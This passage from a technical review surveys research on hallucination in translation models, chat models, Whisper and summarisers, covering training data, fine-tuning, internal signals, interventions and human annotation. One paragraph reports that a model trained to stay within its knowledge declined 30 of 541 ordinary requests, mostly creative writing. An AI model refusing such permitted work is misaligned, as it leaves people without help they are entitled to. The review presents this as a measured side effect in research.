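where the score measures how closely a model's translation of the sentence matches the reference. If the models score 0.95 on a sentence they have trained on and 0.15 on the same sentence when it is new to them, its value is 0.8. An ordinary sentence has a low value, because a model can translate it without having seen it. One of the highest values, 0.94, belonged to a line of German eating noises with the translation "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble".

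Raunak and colleagues then took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random others, and inserted each of 30 common tokens at the start of each sentence. At least one token caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences, but in only 1 of the random ones. This result used a score that compares runs of characters. The gap was smaller with BLEU, a standard measure that compares runs of words (42 against 2), and much smaller when only an exact match counted (8 against 4).

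Memorisation and hallucination are strongly associated, but Raunak and colleagues did not vary memorisation itself. Many of the most memorised sentences are odd, such as chants and sums, and their oddness could make them both hard to learn by rule and likely to trigger hallucinations.

### Four kinds of mismatched training data

Translation data from the web contain pairs in which the target is not a translation of the source. In a second experiment, Raunak and colleagues tested whether such pairs cause hallucination. They added 21,000 of them to 160,000 good pairs, in four different patterns, and trained a new model on each mixture. They then checked by hand how each model translated 21 German sentences.

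| Mismatched pairs added | BLEU on the ordinary test set | Output for the 21 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | No hallucinations |
| 21,000 different sources, each with its own unrelated target | 33.75 | 7 hallucinations, none oscillatory |
| 21,000 different sources that share 21 unrelated targets | 33.26 | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them word-for-word copies of a training target |
| 21 sources, each with 1,000 different unrelated targets | 34.03 | 16 oscillatory hallucinations |
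| 21 mismatched pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | 33.89 | All 21 wrong targets reproduced |

The repeated pairs show only that a model learns what it sees a thousand times. The shared targets are more interesting because none of the 21 test sentences had appeared in that model's training data. Given a sentence about an unpleasant situation to avoid in future, the model wrote that "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". It had learned to produce a stock sentence for a certain kind of source, regardless of the source's content.

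The oscillations may arise because a source with a thousand unrelated targets gives no information about which of them comes next, so the loss favours words that are common in any English sentence. For the same source, the model trained on this pattern began "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades" and then repeated parts of it.

The exact proportions mean little with only 21 sentences. From English to German, the shared targets caused 2 hallucinations instead of 9, and the sources with many targets again led to oscillation, in 10 cases. None of the patterns changed the score on the ordinary test set much, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the problem.

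### When a model's output becomes training data

Developers often train one translation model on the output of another. In knowledge distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's translations. In back-translation, a model translates ordinary target-language text into the source language to create additional training pairs. Raunak and colleagues tested whether this practice increases hallucinations.

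There were too many translations to check by hand, so a program flagged any that were among the 1% least similar in meaning to their source and also either repeated themselves or appeared for several different sources. It flagged 41 translations in the original corpus, 120 when a model trained without added noise retranslated all the source sentences, and 688 when the model trained on shared wrong targets did. For the other three models trained with noise, it flagged between 119 and 136, about as many as for the model trained without it.

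When the models back-translated a million English sentences, the program flagged 7,280 translations from the model trained on shared targets and 5,009 from the one trained on all-different mismatches, but only 3 and 12 from the other two. These counts are estimates, and the program missed most oscillatory output. Even 688 is only about 0.4% of the corpus. Raunak and colleagues didn't train a further model on the new data, so they observed only one round of growth.

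Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, studied M2M-100, a family of encoder-decoder models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on 7.5 billion sentences. Some of its hallucinations were offensive, almost always in languages with little training data, and the same offensive text appeared for many unrelated sources. The corpora behind the training data contained targets that matched these outputs exactly. SMaLL100, a small model distilled from the largest M2M model, produced copies of that model's offensive hallucinations. This is what we would expect from the small experiment with shared targets, although nobody planted the targets here.

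### Exposure bias and unfamiliar text

Clean data do not remove exposure bias, the mismatch between training on reference text and continuing from the model's own output. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) tested whether this mismatch contributes to hallucination. They trained German-English Transformers on medical text, then had them translate medical text and four unfamiliar kinds of text: software, law, the Koran and film subtitles. Two native German speakers judged the output and counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source.

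The models hallucinated in 1 to 2% of the medical sentences and in 33 to 35% of the unfamiliar ones. Many hallucinations read like a medicine package leaflet. A verse of the Koran that tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines," which kept only the "do not" from the source.

To see why the model does not recover from a bad start, Wang and Sennrich measured the probability it gave to each word of the correct translation and of a random medical sentence of the same length. The correct translation was clearly more probable for the first few words, but after that the model gave both about the same probability. So once the first words are wrong, a fluent continuation that ignores the source is hardly less probable than a correct one. On medical sources the trend was similar, but the correct translation had a much larger initial lead, so hallucinations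 rarely started.

The same measurements explain why a more thorough search can make translations worse. Suppose the first word of the correct translation has probability 0.3, and that of an unrelated stock sentence 0.05. Each sentence then has ten more words, with probability 0.5 each in the correct translation and 0.6 each in the stock sentence. Greedy decoding drops the stock sentence at the first word. A wide beam keeps it and finally selects it, because its total probability is about 0.00030 (0.05 × 0.6¹⁰), compared with about 0.00029 (0.3 × 0.5¹⁰) for the correct translation.

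Wang and Sennrich's remedy was minimum risk training, an older method that lets the model generate whole translations during training and scores them. For each source x with reference y, they sampled four candidate translations ỹ and minimised the expected loss, or risk:

risk = ∑ P̃(ỹ | x) × Δ(ỹ, y)

Here Δ is 1 minus a sentence-level BLEU score, so a candidate close to the reference has a small loss. P̃ is the model's probability for the candidate, rescaled so that the four add up to 1:

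P̃(ỹ | x) = P(ỹ | x)^α ÷ ∑ P(y′ | x)^α

The sum in the denominator covers the four candidates, and α controls how strongly the more probable ones dominate. If the candidates have rescaled probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and losses of 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, the risk is 0.66. If training moves 0.2 of the probability from the first candidate to the last, the risk falls to 0.54. The candidates are the model's own output, so the model now trains on the kind of text it will have to continue in use.

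The table gives the share of hallucinations on unfamiliar text. Label smoothing is a common adjustment that keeps a model from assigning too much probability to the reference word.

| Training | Greedy decoding | Beam of 4 | Beam of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| Standard, then minimum risk | 24% | 29% | 33% |
| Standard with label smoothing | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| Label smoothing, then minimum risk | 24% | 26% | 32% |

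Minimum risk training lowered the hallucination rate in every column, by up to about a fifth, but at least 24% of the translations were still hallucinations. It did not improve translation of medical text. The experiment supports exposure bias as a partial cause but does not fully isolate it, because minimum risk training also replaces a word-by-word loss with a score for the whole sentence, which could have helped by itself. Using four candidates per sentence may not remove all of the exposure bias, so the remaining hallucinations can't all be attributed to other causes.

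### What held in larger translation models

These translation experiments used models that are tiny by present standards (42 million parameters in Raunak and colleagues' case), and some of their conclusions have not carried over to larger models. When Guerreiro and colleagues added spelling mistakes, odd capitals or an extra word to the input of the M2M models, hallucinations were almost absent in languages with plenty of training data but persisted in languages with little. In the former, the extra data seem to have removed much of the fragility that Agarwal and colleagues exploited.

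Unfamiliar subjects also had less effect, and hallucination rates on medical text about COVID-19 were not consistently higher than on Wikipedia text. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that a training set of billions of sentences leaves few subjects unfamiliar. Wang and Sennrich's 33 to 35% is therefore best read as the rate for a model trained on only one kind of text. Rates were still high for languages with little training data, averaging over 10% in all three M2M models.

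Later evidence better supports the link between detached hallucinations and training data. When one M2M model hallucinated, another M2M model often failed on the same sentence, particularly if the hallucination was detached. A model trained on different data usually did much better. Larger M2M models hallucinated less on average, but they still produced offensive sentences that came from the training data.

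The distilled model SMaLL100 has only 330 million parameters, but it hallucinated in about 1% of translations out of English, compared with about 3% for its 12-billion-parameter teacher. Guerreiro and colleagues suspect that its shorter decoder, with 3 layers instead of 12, has to rely more on the encoder, and a measurement of source contribution is consistent with this. But SMaLL100 was also trained on a more even mix of languages, so the comparison does not show which difference explains the lower rate. Its translations were also not necessarily better.

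The 2023 chat models ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed in other ways, sometimes answering in the wrong language, adding text, or replying that an English sentence could not be translated into Vietnamese. Almost all of these failures disappeared when the researchers sampled another answer.

### Repetition and invention in decoder-only models

In the translation experiments, oscillatory and detached hallucinations came from different kinds of bad data. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) propose that repetition and invention in decoder-only models are both "fallback behaviours" that appear when a model lacks the facts to answer. To elicit them, the researchers asked for more answers than exist. One prompt began a list of "25 colors" in the Olympic rings, which have five. They then labelled each item as correct, repeated or invented.

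The Pythia models suit this test because they come in eight sizes, all trained on the same data in the same way. The smaller ones mostly repeated earlier items, and the larger ones gave more correct answers but also invented more. The same shift occurred during the training of a single Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, which mainly repeated itself after 2 to 4 billion tokens and invented more as training went on. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, moved the balance further towards invention. When the prompts asked about people who do not exist, the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones.

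Within a single list, a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model almost always followed the same order, giving correct answers first, then inventing some, and finally repeating itself. A higher sampling temperature reduced repetition but produced fewer correct answers and more invented ones, which are harder to notice than repetition.

Part of this result follows from the fixed length of the list, because a model that must give 25 answers and repeats itself less has to fill the remaining places with something else. However, the trend remained when Ivgi and colleagues removed the number from the prompt. They also asked the models to stop when they could recall no more facts. Llama 3 often did stop, but the invented share still grew with model size. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and Ivgi and colleagues acknowledge that further training might teach a model to stop.

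### Fine-tuning on new facts

Instruction tuning may increase hallucination because its example answers contain facts that the model did not learn in pre-training. To imitate such answers, the model has to make statements it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short factual questions such as where a town is located.

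They first established which facts the model already knew. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, taking one greedy answer and 16 sampled ones each time. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct, which was the case for 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions about other facts. Lower accuracy on these questions meant the model had become worse at using what it had learned in pre-training.

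The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and its accuracy on the test questions fell as it learned them. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the fine-tuning set that consists of known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the set is known facts and half is unknown, the formula gives 40.6% when the model has learned all of the known half and none of the unknown half, and 36.4% when it has learned all of both.

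The damage was greatest when every fine-tuning example was unknown. On facts the model had answered reliably before fine-tuning, its accuracy fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training. Stopping early avoided most of the harm, because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then. Removing the unknown examples also worked, and Llama 3's developers followed a similar principle when choosing its instruction-tuning data.

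In another version, Gekhman and colleagues kept the unknown questions but replaced their answers with "I don't know". The model then answered only 58.7% of the test questions, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%. Across all the test questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

### Damage to old facts and a habit of guessing

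Gekhman and colleagues thought the model was learning to give answers without a basis. Their evidence was that training on unknown facts of one kind, such as locations, also lowered accuracy on unrelated kinds, such as who founded a company. But they tested only one model, and later experiments suggest that something else also contributes.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. As a model learned new facts, its accuracy on those it had learned earlier again fell by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy hardly fell when the training data contained no new facts. The researchers then taught a model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random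 codes as names.

The harm depended heavily on the kind of name used, so it did not come only from practice in answering unfamiliar questions. Training on a million facts about realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million facts about codes lowered it by no more than 4. With 10,000 facts, the loss grew steadily as the invented names became more similar to real ones in the model's internal representation, from 2.1 points for codes to 10.3 for fully realistic names.

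Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which each place has a vector k that serves as its address. When the model learns that a new place is in country a, the score of country y for an old place changes by approximately

η × A(y, a) × (k_new · k_old)

where η is the learning rate, A depends only on the two countries, and the last factor measures how much the two addresses overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece. A random code has little overlap with Milan and leaves it almost unchanged.

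Self-distillation was the most effective remedy. The researchers briefly trained the model on known facts, saved a copy, and then added a penalty to the loss whenever the model's predictions moved away from the copy's. This reduced forgetting of old knowledge from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty. Training only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned almost no new ones.

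In a more realistic test, Kaplan and colleagues used 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak, and self-distillation lowered it by 1.7. However, ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy only 2.6 points below its level before any fine-tuning, so the effect in practice may be much smaller than in the experiments with isolated facts.

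Interference between similar names explains why a model forgets, but the model may also have a habit of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the model had known, and the habit would matter most for questions that it could never answer. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Katie Kang and colleagues showed in 2024 that a fine-tuned model answers such questions by imitating the responses paired with unknown examples in its training data, so it guesses if those responses were guesses. Learning a new fact also makes the words of the answer more probable even in unrelated contexts, an effect that Sun and colleagues found in 2025 and that *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes.

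### Limiting training answers to what the model knows

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, moved from short questions to the longer answers that chat models give. They split the answers in about 3,500 real conversations into single claims. Another model wrote five questions for each claim, and the base model answered each question twice. They counted a claim as known if the base model recalled it in answer to at least two of the questions and did not contradict it too often.

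They then trained three versions of Qwen 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on answers whose factual claims were all known, half known or all unknown. Each training set contained the same 302 refusals. The table shows the results when the models wrote biographies of 500 people. "True" means that Wikipedia supports the claim. The figures for false claims are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

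| Known claims in training | Refusals | True claims | False claims (approx.) | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 2,500 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 6,500 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 5,700 | 39.1% |

The refusals support the idea of a learned habit. All three models were trained on equally many refusals, but only the one whose other training answers stayed within its knowledge refused often. The model trained on known claims produced about 4,000 fewer false claims and 1,600 fewer true ones than the model trained on the half-known set. Accuracy was almost the same for the half-known and all-unknown sets, so the steady decline that Gekhman and colleagues found for short answers did not recur. The answers with only unknown claims were also shorter, and the experiment did not control for this.

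A model trained on Becker and colleagues' full set of rewritten answers sometimes refused requests that didn't call for facts. In an instruction-following test, it declined 30 of 541 requests, and most of those 30 were for creative writing.

Later stages of training may reduce false claims without reducing true ones. Becker and colleagues also tested the copies of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, that its developers released after each stage. After instruction tuning, the model made 4,638 true claims and roughly 10,500 false ones in the 500 biographies. After two further stages, which trained it on preferences between answers and on tasks with checkable results, it made 4,860 true claims and about 4,500 false ones, and its refusals rose from 9 to 229. On a second test with a wider range of subjects, the share of true claims rose only from 77.9% to 78.5%.

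## Measurements inside the network during hallucination

The training experiments changed a model's data or loss and examined its output. Other researchers take a trained model and measure what happens inside it while it produces a hallucination. A signal that accompanies hallucination may be a cause or only a symptom. To find out which, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the output changes. The translation studies below mostly measure such signals, while several studies of speech recognition and chat models also change them.

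### How much of each word comes from the source

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much of each translated token comes from the source and how much from the words already written. Their method starts from the score of the token that the model ranks highest and counts this score as 1. It then works backwards through the network, and each neuron divides its share among its inputs in proportion to how much each input raised its value. If neuron j has the share Rⱼ, its input i receives

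Rⱼ × z⁺ᵢⱼ ÷ ∑ₖ z⁺ₖⱼ

where z⁺ᵢⱼ is the amount that input i adds to neuron j, with negative amounts counted as zero. (The full rule also includes a constant term.) A neuron with a share of 0.6 and two inputs that add 3 and 1 passes 0.45 to the first and 0.15 to the second. The total stays constant, so the shares that finally reach the source tokens and the earlier output tokens add up to 1. The part that reaches the source tokens is the source contribution.

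In an English-French model, source contribution fell as the translation grew longer. It was generally higher in models trained on more data. When Voita and colleagues imitated hallucination by giving the model the beginning of an unrelated French sentence, source contribution to its next prediction dropped sharply, even if that beginning was a single token. It dropped least in a model trained with minimum risk training, which supports Wang and Sennrich's view that exposure bias makes a model rely too much on its own preceding words. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) used another measure, ALTI+, and found that a model largely ignored the source after the researchers inserted an unknown-word token into its output.

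In both experiments the researchers had forced wrong words on the model. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) examined hallucinations that an English-Chinese model wrote by itself after small changes to the source, such as misspellings. Source contribution was slightly higher in these hallucinations than in the normal translations, by about 0.1, but it came from only a few source tokens, mostly near the beginning of the sentence. These tokens stayed the same as the model wrote, whereas in a normal translation the important source tokens change from word to word.

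Natural hallucinations, which occur without any tampering, are rare. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, used 3,415 German-English translations that automatic filters had flagged as suspicious and professional annotators had labelled. Of these, 323 were hallucinations. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random other translation, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Low source contribution, measured with ALTI+, reached 0.987 for fully detached hallucinations but 0.849 for hallucinations of all kinds, hardly better than the model's own probability for the sentence (0.830).

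Dale and colleagues found that low source contribution marks the worst natural hallucinations, while Xu and colleagues found no such drop. Neither group used the other's measure, so the disagreement could come from the methods or from the kinds of hallucination studied. Some hallucinating models use the source a good deal but use the wrong part of it, so it is too simple to say in general that the decoder ignores the source.

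Xu and colleagues built a detector with fewer than 400 parameters from the patterns they had found. On natural translations with human labels, it reached an AUROC of 0.914 for German-English and 0.965 for English-Chinese. Without the measure of how little the source pattern changed from word to word, it reached only 0.766 and 0.800. The test sets contained far more hallucinations than ordinary text does. When the detector ranked the translations of 10,000 news sentences, only 45% of its top 20 were hallucinations.

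### Attention that stays in one place

Cross-attention, the decoder's attention over the source tokens, offers another signal. Optimal transport measures how far the attention weights are from a normal pattern. It treats the weights as piles of earth and calculates the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. Suppose a source has four tokens and all the attention falls on the first. Spreading it evenly means moving 0.25 by one position, 0.25 by two and 0.25 by three, for a total of 1.5. If half the attention is on the first token and half on the last, the total is only 0.5.

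*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) applies this method to each of the six decoder layers of the model used for Dale and colleagues' collection. One of its detectors measures how far the model's attention is from an even spread over the source tokens, and another measures how far it is from the attention in known correct translations of similar length. A third, which doesn't use optimal transport, measures how consistently the same source token receives the most attention. The table gives the AUROC for each.

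| Detector | Fully detached | Partly detached | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from even attention | 0.937 | 0.629 | 0.568 |
| Distance from attention in correct translations | 0.801 | 0.770 | 0.790 |
| Same source token stays on top | 0.957 | 0.672 | 0.508 |

Onyshchuk and colleagues conclude that detection weakens from 0.957 for fully detached output to 0.672 for partly detached output and 0.568 for repetition, but the last figure comes from a different detector than the other two. Only the detectors in the first and third rows perform near chance on repetition. Comparison with correct translations detects repetition about as well as it detects fully detached output.

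In a correct translation, attention moves quickly between source positions for roughly the first quarter of the output and then settles. In hallucinated translations, it was concentrated from the first decoding step and moved less. A program might therefore be able to stop a bad translation early, though Onyshchuk and colleagues did not build one. The early timing doesn't show that attention causes hallucination, because poor encoding of the source could produce both the fixed attention and the wrong words. None of these translation studies changed the attention to see whether the hallucination would disappear.

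### Why small errors escape

In Dale and colleagues' collection, ordinary translation errors had about the same source contributions as correct translations. One likely reason is that the contributions are averaged over the sentence. If normal tokens have a source contribution of 0.6 and one invented token among twenty has 0.2, the sentence average falls only to 0.58. Scoring each token separately would avoid this problem, but it would still miss a wrong word that the model derived from the right place in the source.

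That second problem is common in summarisation. Onyshchuk and colleagues used distance from even attention to predict whether news articles supported 1,116 summaries of them. With supported and unsupported summaries given equal weight, the predictions were 57.4% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The 57.4% may overstate the detector's accuracy, because the researchers chose its threshold on the same summaries. MiniCheck, a model trained to compare a text with its source, reached 72.1%.

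Summary D in the Harrowfield example stated that the council had voted to keep the pool open. A decoder could write this while attending to the right words, "voted on Tuesday to close", so its attention would look normal. Source contribution might show that the dates in summaries B and C did not come from the source text, but it would not show which date was right.

### Interventions in Whisper

Hallucinations are easy to count in speech recognition because the correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty. Whisper often outputs text for such recordings, and researchers have tried to prevent this by changing its attention heads, encoder and decoder states.

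*Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) examines self-attention in the decoder of Whisper large-v3, where each layer has 20 attention heads working in parallel. The researchers switched off one head number at a time and played the model 8,732 clips of city noise. With all heads on, the model wrote text for 99.97% of the clips, and for more than half of the clips that text was just "so". Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together reduced the share of clips that produced text to 24.10%. Switching off a fourth head as well made both hallucination and speech recognition worse, so the effects did not simply add up.

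Wang and colleagues then retrained only these three heads on 105 hours of non-speech recordings with empty transcripts. The hallucination rate fell to 15.51%, with almost no loss of accuracy on speech, and outputs longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91. Retraining the whole decoder in the same way reduced the rate to 0.01%, but the model then got every word of real speech wrong. The researchers had chosen the three heads using the same noise clips as in the final test, so the effect may be smaller on other recordings.

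Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, intervened earlier, in the encoder. They used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites an internal state as a combination of many features, few of which are active at once. Theirs had 10,240 features, with 50 active at any moment. They used a simple classifier to find the ten features that best predicted hallucination, then shifted each one in the direction the classifier associated with silence. Doing this in two encoder layers of large-v3 reduced the hallucination rate on the full test set, which also contained some clips labelled as speech or music, from 86.88% to 27.33%.

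The change reduced transcription accuracy much more in Chinese than in English. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. It rose from 2.11% to 3.70% on clearly read English and from 4.02% to 7.58% on a harder English set. On two Chinese test sets, the error rate per character rose from 9.29% to 59.92% and from 10.54% to 66.24%, which makes the transcripts nearly useless. Aparin and colleagues suspect the Chinese results were so poor because the sparse autoencoder had not been trained on Chinese speech. Changing only the last encoder layer left hallucinations in 29.03% of the clips and raised English error rates much less, but Chinese error rates still rose sharply.

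*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* changes the decoder's internal state. Its method compares noise clips that trigger text with noise clips that Whisper correctly leaves empty, and finds the four directions in which their decoder states differ most. It then removes these directions from the state h:

h′ = h − ∑ (h · bₖ) bₖ

where b₁ to b₄ are vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. In a two-dimensional example with one direction, b = (1, 0), the state (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). In the version recommended for use, the program makes this change only if Whisper has already given a probability of at least 5% that nobody is speaking.

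This lowered large-v3's hallucination rate on three sets of non-speech clips from 44.25% to 8.38%, from 76.08% to 2.74%, and from 21.35% to 1.15%. However, Whisper also discarded 2.86% of the clearer speech recordings and 1.40% of the harder ones, up from almost none. When the program changed the state for every recording, hallucination nearly disappeared, but Whisper discarded more than a tenth of real speech.

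The table compares the methods on large-v3, using the same collection of city noise and the same two sets of English speech.

| Intervention | Noise clips with hallucinated text | Word errors, clearer speech | Word errors, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads switched off | 99.97% → 24.10% | 2.12% → 3.57% | 4.07% → 5.98% |
| Three heads retrained | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% | 4.07% → 4.13% |
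| Ten features, last encoder layer | 95.98% → 30.68% | 2.11% → 2.38% | 4.02% → 4.87% |
| Ten features, two encoder layers | 95.98% → 19.88% | 2.11% → 3.70% | 4.02% → 7.58% |
| Four directions removed from the decoder | 76.08% → 2.74% | 4.06% → 6.17% | 5.87% → 6.57% |

The starting rates differ partly because Wang and colleagues counted any text, while the other two groups allowed for Whisper's built-in silence check. Removing the four directions works largely by raising Whisper's estimate that nobody is speaking, which makes that check stricter.

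These experiments show that the altered parts affect whether Whisper writes text for noise. They don't locate a single origin, because changes to the encoder and to the decoder both reduce hallucination. A lower hallucination rate can also result from damage to the model, so an intervention is informative about hallucination only if the model can still transcribe speech afterwards. When Aparin and colleagues changed the first encoder layer of the small Whisper model, hallucination fell to 0.89%, but the word error rate on clear English speech rose to 124%. (It can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.)

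A separate program that removes silence and noise before transcription may be the better choice for practical use. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts* reports that WhisperX, which works this way, had an average hallucination rate of 5.24%, against 4.09% for the recommended version of the new method. But WhisperX made fewer word errors than unmodified Whisper and discarded none of the speech recordings.

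### Familiar names and the decision to answer

Decoder-only chat models have no cross-attention to inspect, and people often ask them questions without providing a source. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, traces the internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it responds. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, reports that Claude declines to answer by default and answers only when features that respond to familiar people and things inhibit this default. As VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* explains, hallucinations can occur when this mechanism misfires, because the model may recognise a name without having the fact the user wants. A model that had often seen the name of the Canal Street pool, but never its opening date, would be at risk of this kind of error.

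In an earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando et al. had already found such features in Google's Gemma 2. They identified directions in the model's internal state that distinguish known from unknown films, cities, players and songs. Strengthening one or the other could make the model refuse questions about known entities, or invent details about unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused. A model can also recognize an entity but give false information about it. In the forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when asked in Arabic, and steering worked on this false answer too.

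A signal can also identify unknown names perfectly but be useless for preventing fabrication. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that separated every invented name from the real ones. Yet when the model was asked for the capital of "Norlandia", its internal state was already leading it to repeat the beginning of the name. The detection direction made refusal words less likely, so strengthening it would push the model towards fabrication.

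Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used 784 factual questions to test whether declining is the default in other models. It seemed to be for Llama 3.2 3B, which refused 97.5% of the questions it failed to answer correctly about events after its training data ended. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B showed the reverse, giving 402 wrong answers and refusing only 147 questions, all about recent events. Kazei found internal features that marked Qwen's refusals but found none, among 32,768 features, that marked its wrong answers in general. Trying to answer appears to be this model's default, so its ordinary process produces a wrong answer when the fact is missing.

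Kazei then pushed Qwen's internal state towards refusal just before it wrote its first word. On 30 questions that the model had previously answered wrongly, 97% of the new responses began with typical words of refusal, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only 30% were actual refusals. In the rest, the model went on to answer. Forcing it to begin with those words, without changing its internal state, had about the same effect. A push in the opposite direction turned 77% of 30 refusals into wrong answers and revealed almost no hidden knowledge. The signal controls how the response opens but has little influence on whether the model has the fact.

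Correctness may be harder to predict from a model's internal state than refusal. Kazei compared a classifier that read the state with classifiers that saw only the question, using a public set of questions about subjects of varying fame. Reading the state improved the prediction of correctness by 4.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B. The improvement was only slightly larger for a bigger Qwen model, so size does not explain the gap. Kazei suspects a difference in later training, because Llama 3's developers had trained it to refuse questions that it had answered confidently but wrongly.

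## Human judgements of how much added content is true

Somebody has to look up added content to establish whether it is true, because measurements inside a network can suggest only that a word did not come from the source. Several research groups have asked annotators to mark the unsupported parts of machine-written texts, and a few have also had them check those parts against the web. This is the most direct way to measure truth, but the results depend heavily on whether annotators judge single words, names or whole summaries, and on how they treat claims they can't check.

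### One-sentence summaries of BBC articles

Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles and five one-sentence summaries of each, four by models and one by the journalist who wrote the article. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 pairs and marked any words in the summary that the article did not support. A summary counted as hallucinated if it contained a word that all three had marked. The table gives percentages of the 500 summaries from each source.

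| Writer | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Supported or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that can copy words from the article | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 26.9 |
| Transformer without pre-training | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 25.3 |
| Transformer with pre-training | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 34.7 |
| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | Not checked |

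The journalists added unsupported content about as often as the models. Their "summary" is the article's introductory sentence, which may include a name or date that doesn't appear in the rest of the article. Models trained on such pairs learn to add details at a similar rate, as we would expect from the theory of calibration, but the details they add aren't based on reporting.

Annotators checked 1,869 of the models' summaries using the article, Wikipedia and Google to find out how many of the additions were true. A summary counted as true only if all three annotators judged it true, which they were supposed to do only if they found support for everything in it. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' summaries were true and left them out of the check.

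They conclude that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. More precisely, few summaries containing one were true as a whole. For the pre-trained model, 64.1% of all summaries had an extrinsic hallucination, and 6.6% had one but were still true. So about one in ten of the summaries with an extrinsic hallucination were true, compared with about one in thirty for the copying network.

The pre-trained model had the highest share of fully supported summaries and the highest share of summaries that were unsupported but true. Comparing it with the other Transformer, which has the same basic design, gives a fair idea of what pre-training contributed. Pre-training raised the first share from 20.7% to 26.9% and the second from 4.6% to 7.8%.

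The GPT model that added "2016" to its summary of the Zac Goldsmith article was left out of this count because its automatic scores were too low. Under this rule, its correct date would have received no credit, because the same sentence contained the invented name "Zac Goldwin".

Annotators agreed more when judging truth than when marking unsupported words. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.88 and 0.91 for truth and between 0.67 and 0.73 for unsupported words.

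### Names, dates and numbers judged one at a time

*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) reports a much more favourable result. Cao and colleagues extracted 2,838 entities, such as names of people and places, dates and numbers, from 800 summaries that the pre-trained model BART wrote of BBC articles. For each entity, annotators judged whether the article supported it and, if not, whether it was true.

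| Label | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Factual hallucination | 441 | 15.5% |
| Non-factual hallucination | 421 | 14.8% |
| Intrinsic hallucination | 55 | 1.9% |

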